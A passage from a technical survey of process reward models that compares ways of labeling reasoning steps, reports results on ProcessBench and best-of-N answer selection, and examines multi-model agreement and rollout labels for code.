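| Xie and colleagues' rollout labels | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| The same, after the judge's correction | 128,000 | 44.3 |
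| The same, after relabeling | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Xie and colleagues' gain of 27 points comes from a direct comparison on the same solutions, although the separate accuracies they report for the middle stage imply an F1 of about 47, not the reported 44.3. The relabeling seems to have worked in a different way than they intended. On OlympiadBench, the PRM passed about 60% of flawless solutions at every stage, while the share of errors it located rose from 12.6% to 22.5% and then to 35.8%. The labeling also takes a lot of computation, because about a million steps with eight rollouts each require about eight million rollouts, and the judge has to read every successful one.

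Ding and colleagues' headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, is less informative because 19.9 is the score of the base model prompted as a judge, before any PRM training. A fairer test used 100,000 solutions and combined labels from the judge QwQ-32B with either ordinary or denoised rollout labels. Denoising raised the F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. The PRM without a judge is also weak on hard problems. It passed only 53.1% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. In a check of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical ones.

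A retest in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests that SCAN's label adjustment accounts for a small part of its success. The adjustment raised the average F1 from 27.8 to 29.1 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM and from 21.8 to 25.9 for a 3-billion-parameter one when applied to Math-Shepherd's solutions with an older completer. The retest adjusted labels across the existing dataset instead of selecting problems that the completer could solve. That selection and newer models may explain much of the difference from the original results.

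Both methods choose answers modestly better than majority voting does. With best-of-8 selection on four test sets, Ding and colleagues' PRM reached 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting. Xie and colleagues' PRM reached 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for majority voting, using a different policy and partly different test sets.

### A step reward hidden in an outcome reward

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, obtain step scores from a model trained only on final-answer labels. They start with two copies of a language model. One is trained, and the other stays fixed as a reference. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference assign to a solution y, the outcome reward is

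r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a positive constant. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. One version uses cross-entropy, as for an ordinary ORM. Another uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares a right solution with a wrong one.

A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. After t steps, the partial sum is

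qₜ = β log [π(y₁…yₜ) / π_ref(y₁…yₜ)]

To see what qₜ measures, imagine that the reference model finishes the solution from step t in every possible way. By definition, e^(r(y)/β) equals π(y) / π_ref(y). Averaging this ratio over the continuations c, each weighted by its probability under the reference, gives

Σ π_ref(c | y₁…yₜ) · π(y) / π_ref(y) = [π(y₁…yₜ) / π_ref(y₁…yₜ)] · Σ π(c | y₁…yₜ)

The last sum is 1, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of both sides and multiplying by β gives

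qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)]

where E is the average over the reference's continuations. The partial sum is therefore a soft average of the outcome reward still to come. It lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum. If two equally likely continuations have rewards of 0 and 1, the soft average is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05. A large β gives something like a soft rollout label, and a small β something like a hard one.

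The reward for a step is the change in this quantity:

qₜ − qₜ₋₁ = β log [π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

It is positive if the trained model finds the step more probable than the reference does, and negative if it finds it less probable.

Suppose a train travels for 3 hours at 80 km/h and then covers another 60 km. The table shows the scores for a three-step solution with an error in its second step, calculated from invented probabilities with β = 1.

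| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Step reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In 3 hours it covers 240 km. | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2. 240 + 60 = 310 km. | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 | −1.90 |
| 3. The train travels 310 km. | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | −1.71 |

The total of −1.71 is the outcome reward. In the cross-entropy version, it corresponds to a 15% chance that the answer is right. The step rewards indicate that the error is in step 2.

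The same numbers illustrate the soft average. After step 1, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5. Suppose the only alternative to step 2 is the correct sum, 300, which has probability 0.60 under the reference and 0.96 under the trained model. The ratios after step 2 are then 0.15 for the wrong sum and 2.4 for the right one. Weighted by the reference's probabilities, they average 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.5, the same as the ratio after step 1.

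### How well the implicit scores work

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. For each MATH500 problem, they scored solutions by their lowest step reward and selected the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 from each of three policies. Average accuracy over these nine settings was 50.4% for the model trained with the DPO loss, 48.4% with cross-entropy and 45.7% with KTO. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8%. Ranking solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probabilities, without reward-model training, gave 45.8%.

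The abstract claims that the method beats this baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data. But the detailed results report 38.8 times less computation for collecting the data and training the model, and both methods used the same problems and solutions. The method needs less because it doesn't run rollouts. Scoring takes more computation, since both the trained model and the reference have to process each solution. This raised the total computation for generating and scoring solutions by about 10% for a 70-billion-parameter policy and 50% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Dropping the reference when scoring hardly affected accuracy in the paper's tests.

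Yuan and colleagues also continued training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd-style step labels. Its average across nine results fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and a different training method might work better.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* retested implicit PRMs and got less favorable results. An implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy on Math-Shepherd's solutions averaged 49.6% accuracy in selecting answers, below both a PRM trained on the rollout labels (53.8%) and majority voting (50.2%). Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 32.5, higher than the 27.8 from rollout labels but still low. EurusPRM, a released pair of implicit PRMs, scored about 31.

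### What an outcome can reveal about a step

A wrong final answer shows that a solution contains an error, but not which step is wrong. A model can narrow this down by comparing many solutions. If solutions that divide by a certain quantity usually fail and those that multiply by it usually succeed, the model can learn to give the division a low score. When several solutions to one problem share opening steps, they also act as rollouts from those steps.

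But these comparisons identify steps that correlate with failure, which may not be the steps that cause it. A clumsy but valid first step may score low because the policy mostly uses it on problems it can't solve, and a false step may score high if it rarely affects the answer. For that reason, Uesato and colleagues cautioned that their ORM's ability to judge steps might not extend beyond school arithmetic.

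Another problem with the implicit reward is that every step's log-ratio enters the outcome reward with the same weight, so training on a wrong answer lowers the rewards of the correct steps as much as that of the mistaken one. Only comparisons with other solutions can undo this.

Yuan and colleagues argue from theory that the soft average could reduce the errors of rollout labels, because it lies between the values behind soft labels, which tend to underestimate a step, and hard labels, which tend to overestimate it. This guarantee is weak because the derivation only requires probabilities to add up to 1, so it holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones. It shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's own outcome reward, but not that this reward is accurate or that a step with a high value is correct. The low ProcessBench scores are therefore compatible with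 the theory.

### Copying the outcome to every step

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels steps more crudely. It labels every step 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the correct steps before an error also get 0.

To reduce the effect of these bad labels, the PRM divides its probability for each step among "right", "wrong" and a third category, the *buffer*, whose probability can be added to that of either label. Suppose a step labeled wrong in a failed solution gets 0.3 for right, 0.2 for wrong and 0.5 for the buffer. The loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36 with the buffer and −log 0.2 = 1.61 without it. If the buffer always counted, the PRM could put all its probability there and learn nothing, so training counts it at random, with a chance equal to the buffer probability. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight because its label is the most reliable.

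Sun and colleagues argue that the random rule makes the all-buffer solution unstable, but their proof is unconvincing because a model that gives the buffer a probability of 0.99 and the other two categories 0.005 each has an expected loss of only about 0.06, whichever label the step has. The experiments are better evidence. With a fifth of the data, the average F1 on ProcessBench was 28.5 with neither the random rule nor the extra weight on the last step, 34.3 with the random rule alone and 49.1 with both, so most of the gain came from the extra weight.

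FreePRM reached an F1 of 53.0 when trained on all of Math-Shepherd's solutions, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on the rollout labels for the same solutions. This is a strong result for such crude labels, but the training looks unstable. The F1 was 41.7 with 40% of the data, lower than with 20%, and only 46.4 with 80%. Repeated runs would show how much of the 53.0 is due to chance.

### Only as sound as the weakest step

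*The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats a solution as correct only if every step is correct. The PRM estimates the probability pₜ that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. If training takes the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome label, the PRM can do well by judging the last prefix alone, because that prefix contains the whole solution. In a trial run, the predictions stayed near zero until the final step, and the PRM became an ORM.

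The method therefore uses a weighted sum, in which more suspicious prefixes count for more:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the PRM's training. P is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the average when α is large. Training treats the weights as fixed when computing the update, because otherwise an early wrong guess about where an error is could reinforce itself.

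The paper proves that, with enough data and a small enough α, the loss is lowest when every prefix is classified correctly. Its main experiments use α = 1, which does not seem to be small enough. For a four-step solution whose only error is in the last step, a perfect PRM would score the prefixes 0, 0, 0 and 1. These scores give a P of 0.98 with α = 0.2 but only 0.48 with α = 1, so training with α = 1 would push up the scores of the three correct prefixes. The paper acknowledges this conflict between theory and practice, but uses α = 1 because that value worked best on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

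The table compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd's solutions. FreePRM's figures come from its own paper, and the others come from *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

| Training method | MATH: errors located | MATH: flawless passed | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: flawless passed | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels | 18.5% | 96.3% | 4.2% | 91.3% | 27.8 |
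| Implicit reward | 41.1% | 32.5% | 24.1% | 26.1% | 32.5 |
| Weakest link | 33.4% | 90.6% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 40.2 |
| FreePRM | 44.8% | 85.5% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 53.0 |

The implicit PRM finds more errors than the one trained on rollout labels, but it also rejects most flawless solutions. The weakest-link method better balances finding errors with accepting flawless solutions, and it was the best at selecting answers in the paper's own comparison, with an average of 55.2%. That comparison did not include FreePRM, whose reported F1 is much higher.

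The weakest-link assumption fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, because the outcome label then marks every step as correct. To test the effect, the paper trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on 30,000 PRM800K solutions. Each solution was labeled by whether human annotators had found any error in it, which is more reliable than labeling by the final answer. The PRM's average F1 was 64.3, and it fell to 62.0 when 20% of the correct solutions were replaced with flawed ones labeled correct.

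This is reassuring for moderately difficult problems. Nearly a fifth of ProcessBench's right-answer solutions to MATH problems contain errors, which is close to the highest rate tested. But for Omni-MATH problems the share is about half, well above the tested range. The errors in real right-answer solutions may also be harder to learn from, because they tend not to have affected the result.

Self-correction also breaks the assumption. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and backtracks, its final reasoning may be sound even though the prefix once contained an error. The paper proposes removing the retracted steps and scoring only the remaining reasoning at each point. It describes this as a conceptual extension and does not test it.

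## How good are the open reward models at finding errors and picking answers?

Since Math-Shepherd, open reward models for mathematics have become much better at finding errors, but only slightly better at picking answers. The table lists the main models with their average F1 on ProcessBench. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled most of the training example counts for *GenPRM*, a paper about their own model of the same name. EurusPRM, from Ganqu Cui and colleagues, learned its step scores from final answers alone.

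| Model | Released by | Year | Base model | Source of labels | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Peiyi Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 7B model | Rollouts | 445,000 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | RLHFlow | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Rollouts | 273,000 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | RLHFlow | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Rollouts | 253,000 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Skywork | 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math | Unknown | Unknown | 36.4 |
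| Skywork-PRM-7B | Skywork | 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math | Unknown | Unknown | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Alibaba's Qwen team | 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| EurusPRM, stages 1 and 2 | Cui and colleagues | 2025 | 7B model | Final answers | 463,000 and 30,000 | 31.2 and 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen team | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Rollouts and judge | Disputed | 73.5 |
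| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Qwen team | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Rollouts and judge | Disputed | 78.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Tan and colleagues | 2025 | 7B model | Judge | Unknown | 74.3 |
| R-PRM-7B | Nanjing University and China Mobile | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Humans | 289,000 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Rollouts and judge | 23,000 | 75.2 |
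| GenPRM-32B | Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Rollouts and judge | 23,000 | 77.6 |

PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset behind two of these models, has an MIT license, which permits commercial use.

The papers give different figures for how much data the Qwen team used to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Zhao and colleagues report about 344,000 examples, while *R-PRM* (Shuaijie She, Junxiao Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.8 million. The lower figure is exactly 40% of 860,000, so it probably comes from Zhang and colleagues' smaller filtering experiment. The PRM from that experiment did only about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on judge labels, which had an F1 of 46.5, so the higher figure is more plausible for the released models.

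### General models as critics

The scores from 2024 and January 2025 are now mostly out of date. The highest ProcessBench score in these comparisons came from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general-purpose model rather than a PRM. It scored 87.9 with a single attempt per solution when Zheng and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to critique the solutions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, scored 83.7 in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, also higher than any PRM in the table. Reasoning models have become far better at mathematics since then, so a current one would probably score even higher.

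It is hard to say how much better, because the benchmark's ceiling is somewhere below 100. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems. They also discarded solutions that annotators couldn't agree on, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

Prompting a model to find errors only works if the model is capable. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 5.1. Training in mathematics didn't help, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5. It accepted nearly all error-free solutions but located only 36% of the errors in MATH solutions. These open models used a majority vote over eight critiques, whereas most PRMs score a solution in one pass without generating text. A PRM's main remaining advantage in finding errors is therefore that it needs less compute.

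An outcome reward model (ORM) can also find some errors. Zhang and colleagues gave the ORM Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B each prefix of a solution as if it were complete. The ORM's F1 was 38.9, higher than that of Math-Shepherd, both RLHFlow models and both EurusPRM models. The ORM is much larger than those models, but the result again shows that a model can learn something about steps without step labels.

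Some of the differences in the table depend on the threshold, the score below which a step counts as wrong. For the Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part. On another benchmark, PRMBench, Shuaijie She and colleagues used 0.5 for all models and found that the PRM trained on PRM800K would have scored 8.2 points higher with its best threshold.

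### Reward models that write out a check

A *generative reward model* writes an analysis of a step before it gives a verdict, so it can write out calculations that an ordinary PRM would have to do without writing. Its score for the step is the probability it assigns to the answer "yes".

One problem in ProcessBench is to find the smallest two-digit prime whose digits form a composite number when reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution being scored correctly identified 19 as prime but didn't reverse its digits, and its last step gave 23 as the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave that step a score of 0.99. R-PRM, which writes analyses, rechecked 19 and gave the step 0.05.

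Zhao and colleagues made GenPRM's training data from the 7,500 MATH training problems:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 2,048 solutions per problem. If they were all right or all wrong, the problem was dropped.
2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct ran rollouts from each step. It ran 128 on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 32 on those it solved at least 90% of the time, and 64 on the rest.
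3. A step counted as correct if its success rate was at least 0.8 times that of the previous step.
4. QwQ-32B wrote an analysis of each step and a Python script to check it. It then saw the script's output and gave a verdict.
5. A solution stayed in the dataset only if the rollout labels and a judge's labels agreed on every step. This removed about 51% of solutions and left 23,000.

The rule in the third step is stricter than the any-success rule. In the museum problem, the success rate fell from 0.875 to 0.125 at the flawed fifth step, a ratio of 0.14, so this rule places the error at step 5, whereas the hard labels place it at step 6. EpicPRM's similar rule compares each step with the bare problem instead of the previous step. GenPRM's rule can miss a gradual decline. Five steps that each lower the success rate by a fifth would all pass, though together they cut it by two thirds. The rule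 can also reject a sound step by chance, which happens about 11% of the time if the true success rate stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses 64 rollouts.

The choice of labeling rule made little difference. GenPRM-7B had an F1 of 75.2 with this rule, 73.2 with the any-success rule, and 72.3 when a step counted as correct only if it did not lower the success rate. The agreement filter probably removed many of the labels on which the rules differed.

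Writing the analysis mattered much more. The table compares versions of GenPRM-7B that Zhao and colleagues trained to write different kinds of output. The versions that write a check judged each step by a majority vote of eight checks.

| What the model writes before its verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, without running it | 64.2 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis in words | 78.8 |
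| Analysis in words, then code with its output | 80.5 |

Running code added less than two points to the analysis in words, so most of the benefit doesn't require a Python interpreter.

GenPRM's training set is small but may have taken a lot of compute to make. About 47,000 solutions went into the filter. If they averaged six steps, with 64 rollouts per step, the labels took about 18 million rollouts, more than half of the estimated 30 million for Math-Shepherd. Generating the analyses with QwQ-32B took additional compute.

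R-PRM relies on human labels. Shuaijie She and colleagues took steps from PRM800K and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write four analyses of each. Each analysis covered the earlier steps and the current step's purpose, data source and calculations. They kept the 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They then trained the model with DPO on 269,000 pairs, each with one analysis that reached the right verdict and one that didn't.

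DPO raised the average F1 from 65.2 to 70.4, but it also made the model stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of errors it located rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 75.5% to 65.6%. The paper reports a gain of 11.9 points over the ordinary PRM trained on PRM800K, but the gain should be 13.9 points. The paper lists the ordinary PRM's average as 58.5, while the four scores in the same row average 56.5.

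R-PRM outperforms Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, a set of 6,216 examples that also tests for redundant steps, circular arguments and missing conditions. It scored 66.8 to Qwen's 65.5, whereas Qwen leads by three points on ProcessBench. The best critic, o1-mini, scored 68.8 on PRMBench, a smaller lead over the PRMs than it has on ProcessBench. Some of its large lead on ProcessBench may therefore be specific to locating the first error.

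ThinkPRM, described in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), needed even less training data than GenPRM. It is a set of generative PRMs with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 synthetic examples with 8,000 step labels in total. On ProcessBench, these models beat ordinary PRMs trained on about 100 times as many labels by up to eight F1 points. The base models could already reason at length, so the fine-tuning probably taught them the task and its format more than mathematics.

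### What extra computation buys

A generative PRM can check a step several times and average the verdicts. Eight checks raised GenPRM's F1 from 57.3 to 63.4 with 1.5 billion parameters, from 75.2 to 80.5 with 7 billion, and from 77.6 to 82.6 with 32 billion. With eight checks, GenPRM-7B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 in one pass. Even the largest GenPRM scored slightly below QwQ-32B, the model that wrote GenPRM's training analyses. R-PRM's F1 rose from 62.8 with two checks per step to 67.6 with four.

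The PRM uses many tokens when it has to choose among many solutions. Shuaijie She and colleagues ran ten checks per step by default, and at that rate, scoring eight solutions of eight steps each takes 640 written analyses. The same tokens could instead generate many more solutions to vote on. Zhao and colleagues compared these two uses of tokens on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Taking a majority vote over more solutions worked better on a small token budget. GenPRM became worthwhile only on large budgets, once voting had stopped improving.

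The policy can also use a written analysis to revise its solutions. Zhao and colleagues gave the policy GenPRM's criticism of the steps GenPRM had rejected, and the revised solutions were more accurate than when the policy used its own criticism or a reasoning model's. Accuracy kept rising with further rounds of revision.

### Do the models pick better answers?

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues had each reward model pick one of eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for each problem, and they averaged accuracy over seven test sets. The last column of the table shows how often each PRM found the first error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error. The column pools all 521 because Zhang and colleagues' averages give the seven solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

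| Selection method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy | Errors found despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 66.2% | – |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 61.6% | 21% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 62.0% | 21% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 64.2% | 14% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 64.2% | 10% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 64.2% | 18% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 64.8% | 17% |
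| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 64.9% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (ORM) | 38.9 | 68.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3% | 66% |

Only the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models and the ORM beat majority voting. At least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have beaten majority voting by 8.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM gained 1.4 of those points, and the 72-billion-parameter one gained 3.1.

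The two Qwen PRMs are the best in the table at finding errors and better than the other PRMs at picking answers. Among the rest, the two abilities are hardly related. RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B has the lowest F1, yet it picks answers as well as the PRM trained on human labels, whose F1 is more than twice as high.

The 72-billion-parameter PRM beat the ORM by only 0.4 points. Its lead comes from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, while the ORM was better on four of the other five test sets. With a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, this PRM scored 70.7% and the ORM 70.8%. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.9% with that policy, slightly below the majority vote's 70.2%, so this is another case where a small reward model did not help a large policy.

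The results are similar with 64 solutions per problem, which Zhang and colleagues tried on six mostly harder test sets. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 56.1%, the majority vote 56.3%, the large PRM 59.2% and the ORM 60.5%. The ORM's lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, where it solved 11 of the 30 problems and the large PRM solved 7. On the other five test sets, the large PRM was ahead by a point on average. A large PRM has no clear advantage over an ORM of the same size in any of these experiments, though the two models' training data may differ.

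General models also had trouble picking answers. When QwQ-32B-Preview judged each step and the solution with the highest share of steps it judged correct was chosen, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3%, below majority voting. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when the model instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. Direct comparison probably makes it easier to notice where two solutions diverge.

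R-PRM did somewhat better than majority voting in Shuaijie She and colleagues' own test, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six test sets. Using R-PRM to choose among eight solutions gave 49.6% accuracy, 8.6 points higher than a single solution, while majority voting gained 7.0 points. R-PRM also beat the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 1.6 points, but that lead amounts to three problems in AMC23 and one in AIME 2024. The older model was slightly ahead on the other four test sets.

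### Why best-of-N misleads as a test

Best-of-N evaluation scores only final answers, so it can reward a PRM for missing an error. Suppose seven of eight solutions reach wrong answers and the eighth reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. A perfect step checker would reject all eight and have to guess, while a PRM that overlooks the two mistakes but recognizes a plausible answer would pick the eighth and get full credit.

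Solutions that reach the right answer despite an error in their reasoning are common on hard problems. They make up about half of ProcessBench's right-answer solutions from Omni-MATH, and Zheng and colleagues saw higher rates on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when people checked right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the policy in their best-of-8 test. Every PRM in the table except Zhang and colleagues' own two missed at least two thirds of these errors.

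A PRM can also get a good best-of-N score by judging the answer instead of the steps. Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and both EurusPRM models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step of a seven-step solution, it would fall on the final step 14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by optimizing PRMs for best-of-N. The training labels are a simpler explanation for at least three of the four models, because Math-Shepherd's rollout label for the last step is the outcome label, and EurusPRM was trained only on outcome labels.

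The best way to combine step scores also depends on how the labels were made, so using one rule for all models favors some of them. Zhang and colleagues used the product of the step scores in their main comparison, and this choice rarely lowered the rollout-trained models' results by more than about a point.

Best-of-N is still the right test for someone who only wants more correct answers, but it gives little information about whether a PRM can find mistakes.

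### Agreement between different models

Other methods may be better than a PRM if the aim is only to pick answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) tested whether agreement between different language models picks better answers than trained reward models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel of four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. The method selects the solution whose answer matches those of the most panel members and breaks ties by the most frequent answer among the 12.

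AceMath-72B-RM in the table is an outcome reward model, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last row shows the share of problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was right.

| Selection method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
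| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Agreement with the panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

On MATH500, the panel's lead is statistically significant over both Qwen PRMs and ThinkPRM, but not over AceMath. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On GPQA, the panel's lead is not significant over either the 72-billion-parameter PRM or majority voting. The test is also hard for the PRMs because they had to pick a solution outright. Using their scores to weight a majority vote instead worked better in several of the earlier experiments on MATH500.

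Liu attributes the result to differences in the models' errors. If wrong answers scatter while right ones coincide, the most frequent answer is usually right. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. Agreement fails when all the models share a misconception. For M models with average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, Liu estimates the chance that they unanimously give the same wrong answer as

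sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1

Here s is the probability that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs. The product of the remaining factors is the probability that all M models err. With four models, a = 0.7 and s = 0.5, unanimous errors would occur on 0.05% of problems if the models erred independently. With a correlation of 0.47, they would occur on 0.7%, about 14 times as often.

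The panel of four models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, where the limited choice of options makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. The paper describes the rate as near zero in competition mathematics, but it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench. Agreement is still a useful sign of reliability on easier problems. On MATH500, all four models agreed on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right.

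It is less clear how much of the panel's advantage comes from its models making different errors and how much from the other models being stronger. On AIME 2024, the panel's own majority answer was right 70.0% of the time, whereas a perfect choice among Qwen3-235B's 12 solutions would have reached only 56.7%, so someone with access to the panel would do better to ignore those solutions. Liu tested whether different errors explain the advantage by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from the same models, with average accuracy held equal. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Liu also acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the best single member when the models differ greatly in strength.

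The GPQA results deserve the least weight. None of the selection methods got above 36% on a test with four options per question, and the grading was sometimes too strict. The panel was marked unanimously wrong on six questions, but Liu found that two of those answers were right and only phrased differently from the reference, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4".

Agreement requires no reward-model training, but each problem needs four extra solutions from large models. Liu reduces this number by running two models first and the other two only if the first two models' answers differ. This took an average of 2.2 solutions per MATH500 problem and was as accurate as running all four models. Like majority voting, the method works only when a program can compare the final answers. It can't score a partial solution during a search or show where a solution went wrong, so those tasks still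 require a PRM or a critic.

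## Do automatic step labels work for code, proofs and other subjects?

Rollout labels rely on a final answer that can be automatically compared with a reference. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so code needs a different check. Coding datasets usually supply tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A rollout succeeds if the finished program passes every test.

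### Unfinished programs

Suppose a policy is writing a Python function that averages the positive numbers in a list, and its first three lines are:

1. `def mean_positive(xs):`
2. `total, count = 0, 1`
3. `for x in xs:`

The count should start at 0, but tests can't detect the error yet because a loop without a body is a syntax error and the program won't run. A completer has to finish the program first, and it may compensate by resetting the count in the next line or dividing by `count - 1` at the end. The second line then gets a hard label of 1. If the completer changes the division, the line arguably deserves that label, because the finished program is right. A line of mathematics is usually true or false when the policy writes it, but whether a line of code is a mistake often depends on what follows. The value of a prefix is therefore a more natural target for code than the correctness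 of a line.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* that checking intermediate steps matters less in code, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests. How unlikely that is depends on how strict the tests are. The best 7-billion-parameter model trained in *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored 87.0% on the Python problems of MBPP but 76.2% on MBPP+, which has stricter tests.

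### Choosing among programs

Zihan Wang and colleagues applied their rollout method to MBPP, treating each line of a program as a step. They trained the reward models on only 384 problems and tested them on 500 others. PaLM 2-S wrote 32 programs per problem and 32 completions from each line. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the reward models chose among programs written by three policies. The PRM scores a program by summing log[p / (1 − p)] over its lines, where p is a line's score.

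| Policy | No selection | ORM | PRM, all lines | PRM, last three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 41.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | 42.4 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

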